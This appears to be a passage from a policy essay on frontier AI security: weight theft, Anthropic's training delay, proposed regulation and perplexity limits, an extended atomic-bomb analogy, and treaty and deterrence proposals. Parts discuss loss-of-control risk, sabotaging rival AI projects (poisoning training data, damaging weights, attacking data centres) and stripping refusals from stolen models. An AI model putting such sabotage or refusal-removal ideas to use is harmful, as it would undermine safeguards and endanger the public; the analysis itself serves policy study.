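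The earlier figures show when such a delay is worthwhile. With *V* = 10, *L* = 40 and a 40 per cent chance of theft, training the model is worth −6. Suppose a delay reduces that value by 1 through lost business and time. If the delay lowers the chance of theft to 20 per cent, the model is worth 10 − 1 − 8 = 1, and the developer can go ahead. If it lowers the chance only to 35 per cent, the value is −5 and the developer should keep waiting. The break-even chance of theft is 9/40, or 22.5 per cent. On this reasoning, the developer should end the delay when security is good enough, whatever the date. Amodei's readiness to extend the delay is consistent with this, but he hasn't committed to a publicly testable condition for ending it.

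### Who can check

For both pauses, the public relies mainly on the companies' own reports. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start.

The same post describes the best evidence for the delay, the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. In it, the company said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights, and listed this among the risks to its business. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did delay a training run. The prospectus is much weaker evidence that the six weeks will make the weights safer.

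In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. He called this the key step for verifying promises to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. An evaluator could check the computing schedule to see whether a large run had started, and could also ask how an intruder would reach the weights.

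Companies have fallen somewhat short of this. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks they are doing useful things but haven't given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings in November. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed public account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief. But an evaluator could report whether the company had delayed the training run and whether the new protections had passed their tests, without explaining how the protections work.

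### If a less careful rival carries on

The usual objection to holding back is that a less careful company will then take the lead and build the same capability with worse security.

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it. According to TIME, OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and set off the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid. He told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". It probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars and delayed the race by months at most. A company that doesn't train a model gives up more than Anthropic did, because Anthropic kept its model and could go on improving it.

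It is less clear that rivals exploited the delay of 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google probably trained them before it could have known of Anthropic's plans, so the releases show that a competitor was moving quickly but reveal little about how it responds to a pause. The six-week delay is also a modest part of the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months. If Anthropic recovered none of the time, the delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead.

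One company's caution does limited good if a state can steal a comparable model from a company with weaker defences. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and the chance of theft over some period is 40 per cent at the first and 50 per cent at the second. If the two risks are independent, the chance that a state gets at least one model is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 per cent. If only the first company halves its risk, the combined figure falls to 60 per cent. If both do, it falls to 40 per cent. This is an argument for rules that bind all frontier developers. Amodei makes a similar point about safety standards in general, that a single company's failure could endanger the public.

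Some companies have tried to meet the objection by promising to stop only if their competitors do, so that keeping the promise never puts them behind. But a single refusal then releases every company from its promise. If each of four rivals independently has an 80 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all of them do is 41 per cent. Tech Trenches says Anthropic will never have to keep an earlier pledge of this kind, because at least one rival will always refuse.

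A company can also act first and invite others to match it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators. But competitors can copy that without giving up much of their position, while matching a six-week delay sets a company back six weeks. On the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI published a statement saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asking other developers to promise the same. According to Tech Trenches, the statement contains no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

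Companies could agree on a common delay, but Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would know it had reached that point.

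### A regulator that can block training

With a law, developers would not have to trust their competitors' promises, at least within one country. Amodei's position on such a law has moved towards the strictest version of the rule. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of models that could cause catastrophic harm. It also proposed requiring developers to protect weights against insiders and outsiders and to test those defences regularly. In November Amodei proposed that authorities also be able to stop training and internal use.

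Under the November proposal, a company would assess its security before training a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise scornful commentary, notes that they would simulate attacks on the protections for weights and secret methods. WPXI reports that Amodei also wants to stop companies from training or deploying models above set levels of ability unless their protections have improved to match. If testers stole a practice file from any company's servers, including those of a less careful rival, a regulator could keep that company from starting a more dangerous training run until it had fixed the problem.

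A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted to Congress weeks earlier was much weaker. As Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The department would struggle to meet that test by showing that weights were badly guarded, because the harm would depend on a later theft and on what the thief did. The November principles are closer to what the rule needs, but they are not yet a bill.

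Critics doubt that regulators can do the job. thezvi supports the principles but worries that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without becoming any safer, and wants Anthropic to explain how testing and auditing would be enforced. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei ignores how the public would control officials with the power to shut models down. He also expects large companies to write rules that keep smaller ones out. A security requirement would fall hardest on new competitors, because isolated clusters and specialist staff cost about the same whatever a company's revenue, but the theft of a frontier model is no less dangerous when its developer is small.

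American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants the US to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which he thinks leaves room for reasonable precautions, and to seek some agreement with Beijing. thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the worry about China is therefore a weaker objection to a pause. Donald Trump's opposition to broad restrictions may be the more immediate obstacle, although his party lost heavily in the November elections to Congress.

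### A shared limit on how well models predict

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a limit that they can measure during training. On 22 November he proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test document, the model gives some probability *r* to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *r* over all *N* tokens:

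−(ln *r*<sub>1</sub> + ln *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *r*<sub>N</sub>)/*N*.

A lower number means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on text from its own internal code, which the models had not seen in training. The last column converts each result into the (geometric) average probability that the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms:

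| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross a shared limit until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Such a limit would avoid some of the problems with tripwires. Developers can measure how well a model predicts throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit, before they had a finished model to test.

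But the number is a poor guide to what a model can do. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite almost three years of progress between them, because most of OpenAI's gains in that period came from training after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have held back very little of that progress. A thief could also take a model within the limit and improve it with further training.

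Pachocki admits several other weaknesses. For example, developers use different test data, and reasoning at length before answering makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not name a first limit or a date for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, but The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to it.

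The proposal also does not address theft, because its milestone is better monitoring of AI behaviour. A company could meet that condition even if a foreign intelligence service could copy its weights within hours. Developers would have to add a security condition, judged by outside testers. They would also have to consider what they publish, since Pachocki concedes that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and a spy could use them to choose which company to target.

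## The atomic scientists' argument that there was no secret to keep

A developer that holds back gains little if its rival can build the same thing alone. Scientists and officials on the American atomic bomb project faced this problem from 1944. They expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb within a few years even if nobody leaked anything, and some of them concluded that the United States should use that time to negotiate international control. People who now argue for an AI treaty because they expect model weights to be stolen reason in much the same way.

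An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium, whose atoms split in a rapid chain reaction. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the Americans built enormous factories to separate it. Plutonium has to be made from uranium in a reactor. So a country could understand how a bomb worked and still be years away from having one.

### From Bohr's memorandum to *One World or None*

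The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for President Franklin Roosevelt. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) later reproduced long passages from it. Bohr pointed out that the project was immense but smaller than expected, and that its scientists kept finding easier ways to make fissile material, which other countries would find too. He wrote that without an agreement, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

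Bohr wanted the leading side to approach the others early, because an offer made after an arms race had begun might look like coercion. In March 1945 he added that safety would require universal access to scientific discoveries and international control of every major technical enterprise, including military ones.

Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, had already agreed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) that the idea of telling the world about the bomb project was "not accepted" and that someone should look into Bohr's activities. "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.

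Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, heard about the two leaders' plans only afterwards. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush complained that Roosevelt had settled postwar relations with Britain on the project without advice from the American group. On 30 September Bush and Conant sent a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, historians trace it to the two scientists' worry that Roosevelt believed in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly. The historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data (2012) summarises the memorandum as a warning that secrecy would not work in the long term. One reason, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*, was that a free country could not keep such a secret for long.

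According to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they proposed instead that an international organisation oversee the free exchange of all scientific information and have access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt.

The fullest version of the argument is in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory and chaired by the physicist James Franck. They noted that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. Secrecy would also become harder in peacetime, when people who had worked on the bomb went back to their universities. The West could not corner the uranium supply either, because the Soviet Union covered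 a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had some.

The scientists also doubted that having more bombs than the enemy would help, because an attacker could hide bombs in American cities in advance and set them off together. The only other protection they could think of was to scatter the country's industry and city populations so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. They admitted this would be staggeringly difficult, but thought the government should start studying it at once.

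The committee's best-known recommendation, against a surprise attack on Japan, rested partly on what the attack would reveal. Using the bomb without warning would destroy the trust needed for an agreement, if one was possible. If not, the attack would start the arms race earlier than necessary, since other countries would no longer have to guess whether the "thing does work". The United States would be better off if the race began after it had built a substantial stockpile, which would take another five or six years. Franck and colleagues allowed that waiting might be worse if Congress would not pay for further work without a demonstration, because leaks could start the race while American research stood still.

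Stimson changed his mind more than once. At Potsdam in July 1945, he doubted that any system of control could work with a police state. By September, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he thought that demanding political reform first would only cause resentment. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) recommended a direct American approach to Moscow, with British backing. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs and to impound those it had, if Britain and the Soviet Union accepted matching limits. Stimson opposed starting with a large conference, which he thought the Soviets would not take seriously.

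He conceded that this might let the Soviet Union build a bomb somewhat sooner. But he cared less about whether it took four years or twenty than about whether the Soviets would be "willing and cooperative partners" by then. He argued that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make them work harder on their own bomb and trust the Americans less. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, instead wanted to press ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The Department of Energy acknowledges that the monopoly did not noticeably intimidate them that autumn.

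The scientists took the case to the public in *One World or None* (Compton, Bohr and colleagues, 1946), a one-dollar book with chapters by physicists, a general and others. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe told readers that almost any industrial nation could be producing bombs in about five years and would not need to steal anything, because there was no essential secret.

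### What the argument depends on

Put together, the texts contain an argument with four steps:

1. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, and the basic science of the bomb is already known abroad.
2. Using or demonstrating the bomb gives away the most valuable remaining fact, which is that it works.
3. Other industrial countries will therefore build one within years, whatever the United States keeps secret.
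4. Since the monopoly will be short, the United States should spend it on getting an agreement.

The important claim was that no secret would last, but the slogan "no secret" slightly overstates the first three steps of the argument. Franck and colleagues accepted that the Americans had engineering methods that even the British did not know, and a report in Time listed that know-how and the huge factories as the advantage that would remain once the method of manufacture was out.

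The fourth step is a judgement about policy, and it doesn't follow from the other three, because Byrnes could accept that the monopoly would be short and still want to make the most of it.

Stimson's position can be written as a small sum. Suppose an early offer costs the United States *d* years of monopoly, each worth *m*, and raises the chance of a lasting agreement by *s*. If such an agreement is worth *G*, the offer pays on average when

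*s* > *dm*/*G*.

Suppose *G* is 40 times the value of a year's monopoly. If the offer brings the Soviet bomb forward by one year, it only has to raise the chance of agreement by 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points. If it cuts the monopoly from twenty years to four, *d* is 16 and the offer has to raise the chance by 40 percentage points. So it mattered a good deal how long the Soviets would take, unless *G* was far larger, as Stimson believed when he wrote of saving civilisation "forever".

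### Guessing the Soviet delay

General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected a much longer monopoly than the scientists did. He thought little of Soviet industry and had worked to buy up the world's best uranium ore. Time reported that he gave a Senate committee an estimate of 20 to 60 years. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel prizewinner who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought that estimate absurd.

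| Who | When | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3–4 years | 1947–48 |
| Groves | Spring 1945 | 20 years | 1965 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3–4 years to overcome the American head start | 1948–49 |
| Stimson | September 1945 | 4–20 years | 1949–65 |
| Groves, to the Senate | By early 1946 | 20–60 years | 1965 or later |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | About 5 years | 1951 |
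| Langmuir | 1946 | Perhaps 3 years | 1949 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima and within two weeks of Stimson's lower limit. His successor, Patterson, had given the same range in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* and said the experts had no doubt that the Soviets could build a bomb unaided. Franck and colleagues had expected other countries to take eight to ten years to catch up with the United States, so they did not treat a first bomb as the end of the American lead.

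The scientists' estimates were closer than Groves's, but the date of the test makes some of them look more accurate than they were. They were estimating how long the Soviets would need on their own, and the Soviets had help from spies. If the bomb would otherwise have come in 1951 or 1952, Seitz and Bethe did best, while Langmuir and the Franck committee predicted it about two or three years too early. Estimates still differed shortly before the test. In July 1949, less than two months before it, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

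### Owning the dangerous steps

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee to work out how international control might function. Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired it, and Bush, Conant and Groves were members. The committee relied on five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company. They included Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and finished their report in about two months. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, assumed that the American monopoly could not last and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

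The obvious scheme was to let every country use atomic energy peacefully, ban bombs and send inspectors to check. But until quite late in the process, a country making fuel for power stations does nearly everything that a country making bombs does. The Franck committee had suggested keeping accounts of every pound of uranium mined. If a plant handled 2,000 kilograms of fissile material a year and its accounts were accurate to 1 per cent, however, 20 kilograms could go missing each year without anyone being sure of it. The committee estimated that one bomb might contain that much. Inspectors would have to prove what the owner intended, and the owner would have a plausible peaceful explanation for everything they could see.

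Barnard and colleagues therefore divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. Mining uranium, producing fissile material and making explosives from it were dangerous, and only an international agency would be allowed to do them. Countries and companies could do the safe work, such as medical research with radioactive materials or running small research reactors.

This made violations much easier to recognise. Any government that owned a separation plant would already be in violation, so inspectors who found one would not have to measure how much material was missing or guess at motives. The agency's engineers would be doing the most advanced work in the field, so they would also know the technology as well as any cheat. The agency would spread its mines and plants among several countries. A government could still seize those on its territory, but everyone would see it do so before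 it had any bombs, and its rivals would have plants of their own to turn to.

The design depended on physical things that are hard to hide. A government that wanted to cheat needed a mine, a large amount of ore, and a plant or reactor. The consultants also relied on "denaturing", mixing fissile material with other isotopes so that it would run a power station but not explode. Franck and colleagues thought that a country might need two or three years to learn to reverse this. Scientists soon became less confident about denaturing.

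The plan also left the United States ahead for some time, because the Americans would hand over their information and plants in stages and keep their bombs during the early ones.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen, presented the American proposal at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the proposed international agency but added firm punishment for violators, and he insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to avoid punishment.

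Acheson thought this was a mistake. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could punish it only by going to war or threatening to, whatever the voting rules were. The original plan aimed to give them early warning so they could decide what to do. Baruch's version gained little in practice and asked the Soviet Union to give up the veto, its main protection in an organisation where the Americans could usually count on a majority.

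Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. All countries would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. Controls would be arranged afterwards, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. The first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Day. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had little effect without Soviet agreement.

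### Could any version have passed?

Historians disagree about how much was lost. Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed*, treats Bohr's proposal as a real alternative that Roosevelt never properly considered. Larry Gerber reads the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which would make the Soviet refusal unsurprising. Barton Bernstein attributes the failure to both governments, since neither would take the risks the other needed. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, *Stalin and the Bomb*, doubts that an earlier approach would have stopped Stalin from wanting his own.

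Holloway's view seems the most likely to be right about the period after Hiroshima. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson proposed approaching him. So *s* in the sum above was probably very small then, and even a generous American offer might have failed. The American public was also, according to Time, stridently against giving up the country's edge in bomb production, so a president who wanted Stimson's deal would have had trouble getting it through Congress.

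The chance before Hiroshima is harder to judge because nobody took it. Acting on Bohr's memorandum might have led to some trust between the allies, or Stalin might have taken what was offered and built the bomb anyway. He would not have learned much from the offer, because his spies had told him about the bomb long before Potsdam. Truman did not know this when he mentioned a powerful new weapon to him there, and Stalin replied that he hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan.

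### What the spies added

The scientists argued mainly that other countries could make the same discoveries themselves, but theft also mattered. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, also passed on information. The bomb the Soviets tested in 1949 was essentially a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

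Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help, which would mean the spies saved it two or three years. Others put the saving at a year or two, or less. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the programme, distrusted the stolen material and used it partly to check up on his own scientists, who had to repeat much of the work. The Soviet Union also needed uranium to make plutonium for the bomb. Its troops and scientists found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, estimated that this saved about a year, which may be nearly as much as the spies saved.

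The American government also disclosed a good deal itself. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had been done. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, officials argued over the report only days before Hiroshima, and the British resisted publication. It described several ways of producing fissile material and confirmed that they had worked. That helped other countries avoid some dead ends, but they still had to obtain uranium.

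### Where the comparison with weights holds

The first half of the argument applies fairly well to AI. Much of the science is public, and a company that announces a new capability tells its competitors that it is possible. OpenAI came close to matching Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability too soon to have copied it, so it must have been working toward similar capabilities already, much as Seitz and Bethe would have expected of physicists elsewhere.

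A stolen weight file, however, is more like a stolen bomb than a stolen design, except that it can be used more than once. The Soviets still had years of mining, reactor building and chemistry to do after receiving Fuchs's information, while someone who steals a model skips the equivalent work and needs only chips. The atomic scientists could assume that theft might shorten the American lead by a year or two. Someone who steals weights can catch up with that model in days, though not with the next one.

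The method of control changes even more. Uranium accounting can work because stolen uranium is missing from the stock. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so an international agency could own every official copy of a dangerous model and still not know that a state had another. Chips are the AI input most like uranium because they are physical and have to be manufactured, and current treaty proposals mostly try to count them. But the same chips can run a dangerous model or a translation service. Unlike possessing a separation plant under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, possessing a data centre would not in itself be a violation, so inspectors would again have to ask what the owner was using it for.

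Training a model without dangerous knowledge is roughly equivalent to denaturing, and here too AI compares badly. Franck and colleagues hoped denaturing would give two or three years before a country could purify the material. *Deep Ignorance* tested its filtered models against less than a day of retraining, and nobody has shown that filtering would protect a large model for anything like two years.

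A violation of an AI treaty might also go undetected. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test within days, and Truman announced the test the following month. Aircraft can't detect a stolen model being used to find flaws in software. A government could keep believing it had a monopoly, and negotiating on that basis, for months or years after losing it.

That is a problem for the advice to use a short monopoly to negotiate an agreement. Bush and Conant turned out to have four or five years, and the United Nations talks took more than six months to reach deadlock. A lead of a few months over public models could be gone before the first vote. If the rival already has the weights, it will not make concessions to get them. The leader would have to offer something else, such as chips or limits on its own next model.

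Stimson's reason for negotiating holds up better than the others if there was no secret to keep, because it didn't depend on the monopoly lasting or on the secret having bargaining value. He assumed that the Soviets would get the bomb and cared most about what relations would be like when they did. A government that expects its rival to steal each new model can make the same case for negotiating early, but the rival may want the weapon more than the agreement, which is the problem that defeated Stimson.

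## International agreement in place of a national lead

Some writers on AI go further than Stimson did. They think a lead that a rival can steal isn't worth the danger of a race, and that the leading country should offer its rival an agreement instead. They are mostly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work.

### A race that defeats itself

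Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this case most fully in *The Manhattan Trap*. They take two beliefs from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence and ask what else follows if those beliefs are right, without trying to predict when superintelligence will arrive or how hard it will be to control. One belief is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage large enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Without these beliefs there is much less reason to race. If superintelligence brought only gradual gains, for example, a country somewhat behind could stay roughly level.

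But if American officials believe both things, Chinese officials presumably do too, and would see an American project as a threat to China's survival. They could try to stop it by sabotage, or by striking data centres and chip factories in the hope of avoiding a wider war. In one war game about such a race, the states that fell behind regularly ended up fighting. China could also steal the weights and the research, and keep pace at little cost.

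The possibility of theft therefore creates a dilemma for the leader. If spies can steal the weights, China shares a lead that the United States paid for. Security strong enough to stop them would take away China's quietest way of keeping up and give it more reason to attack. Intense surveillance may also put off talented researchers, and a project concentrated on one guarded site is easier to destroy. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any security would be perfect, since a spy service can bribe or blackmail staff.

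They consider three ways in which the United States might race without risking a war, and reject them all. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide the project, but its buildings, power use and supply chains would reveal a project of that size. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would make the race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

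The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because real security usually falls somewhere between perfect and useless. A rival that gets some models late, and can't be sure how far behind it is, has a motive to keep spying and a weaker motive to start a war. Still, the argument shows that better security alone would not make a race safe.

Winning the race would also be dangerous. Losing control of an AI system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic. To build such a system before others caught up, a country would probably have to improve its AI very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the system would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, so the race might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

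### Why the game is about trust

Katzke and Futerman think the race between the United States and China is what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each side does better by racing only if the other races. They think that if China holds back, the United States is better off holding back too than winning a race that could bring war, loss of control or dictatorship at home. People who think a race is inevitable often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma instead. In that game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

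The paper illustrates it with these payoffs, here for one side only:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **We race** | 2 | 1 |

Each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (The printed table matches the paper's argument only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than mutual restraint. With these payoffs, neither side has a reason to break an agreement it expects the other to keep, but two sides that distrust each other will both race.

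If the chance that the rival holds back is *c*, holding back is worth 10*c* on average, and racing is worth 2*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 + *c*. Holding back is better when 10*c* > 1 + *c*, or when *c* is above 1/9 (about 11 per cent). Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could survive considerable doubt, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

The 11 per cent threshold for trust depends on a payoff that the paper doesn't defend. The paper scores holding back while the other side races at 0, only one point below a race between both sides, although its own assumptions make holding back alone one of the worst things that could happen to a state. If that outcome is worth −15 instead, each side must be 67 per cent confident that the other will hold back. An uncontrolled superintelligence might be just as bad, which would justify a very low score for a mutual race too. That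 would bring the threshold back down, but only if both governments feared losing control as much as they feared each other.

In another of their examples, American officials believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. They also believe that if they don't build it, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which they consider as bad as that loss of control. A government that cares only about survival would then build it. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance that China builds it to below 10 per cent.

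### An off switch before a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to stop AI development whether or not they have yet decided to. The two work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and compare four directions that events might take:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries jointly build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and later use them to stop frontier development until researchers have good reason to think it safe to resume.
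- **US National Project:** the American government races to build advanced AI and tries to control its development everywhere.
- **Light-Touch:** companies carry on much as they do now.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** progress is slow because countries threaten to wreck each other's projects.

They rate the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or bad values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
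| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These judgements come from two people who think superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone. A reader who finds that unlikely would change the first column, and perhaps the ranking. The low rating for misuse under a national project also assumes the project can keep its weights from terrorists.

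The off switch is the more persuasive half of the proposal. It consists of laws, institutions and technical controls, most of them aimed at chips, that would let governments see and restrict dangerous AI work. Barnett and Scher point out that it would also help against terrorism and instability between states, so people who don't fear extinction might still want one. The halt is a much larger commitment. It might last decades and would delay the benefits of AI throughout. Barnett and Scher admit that it would be difficult to carry out and isn't a complete strategy.

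### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a voluntary halt to AI development would hold. A typical proposal is for every major power to stop once tests show that a model can, for instance, hack well or act autonomously. But militaries want those abilities, and without verification each power would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would continue too.

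*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against an AI race. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, but the paper warns that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk above 10 per cent. It expects states to stop one another by force or the threat of it. Nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Similarly, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project first. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argues that it already exists.

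A rival would begin by spying on the developer's staff and their messages. It could then spoil the training data, make chips fail more often or damage the weights. If that didn't work, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Building the largest data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

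Espionage supports this deterrence by warning a government that a rival is close to something dangerous, and by helping saboteurs find the right target rather than wreck a data centre that only serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues rank the theft of weights with covert damage to training runs, one step above ordinary spying. A state that expects its rival to look inside its laboratories knows that it can't finish a dangerous project unnoticed.

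The same weaknesses also let in other thieves. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for states to monitor and sabotage each other. That is roughly SL3, about where Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly are. But as AI gets better at hacking, it may narrow the gap between what criminal gangs and states can do. A terrorist group with stolen weights has no giant data centre to threaten, and may not care about retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to cooperate in keeping chips and dangerous weights from such groups, even while they threaten each other.

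Theft by a rival state also weakens deterrence. Sabotage can stop a training run, but it can't prevent the use of a copy that someone has already stolen. A state that was behind could steal a nearly finished model, wreck the original and come out ahead. Keeping sabotage secret can also weaken deterrence, because a victim who blames a bug will fix it and try again. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault, which makes a crisis less likely.

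Katzke and Futerman fear the same attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the threat of attack would prevent a project or lead to a war over it, and no past experience settles the question. They agree more about what should come next. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections. On that view, sabotage could be the punishment for breaking an agreement.

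### When a signatory may already have a copy

Most proposals for an AI treaty focus on limiting training, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. Such a limit would not affect a model stolen before the treaty. Suppose that the United States and China agree not to train anything better than today's best model, which is American, and that Chinese spies copied it last month. Even if both countries keep to the agreement, China can remove the copy's refusals and use it to search for flaws in American software and to do AI research. The American negotiators think they have preserved a lead of several months, although China already has the same model.

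The freeze would also make the stolen copy worth more, because no better model could appear and make it obsolete while the agreement lasted.

A thief could also improve a stolen model with further training, which a limit on pretraining alone would not cover. To account for theft, a treaty therefore has to limit how states run and improve powerful models, as well as whether they train new ones.

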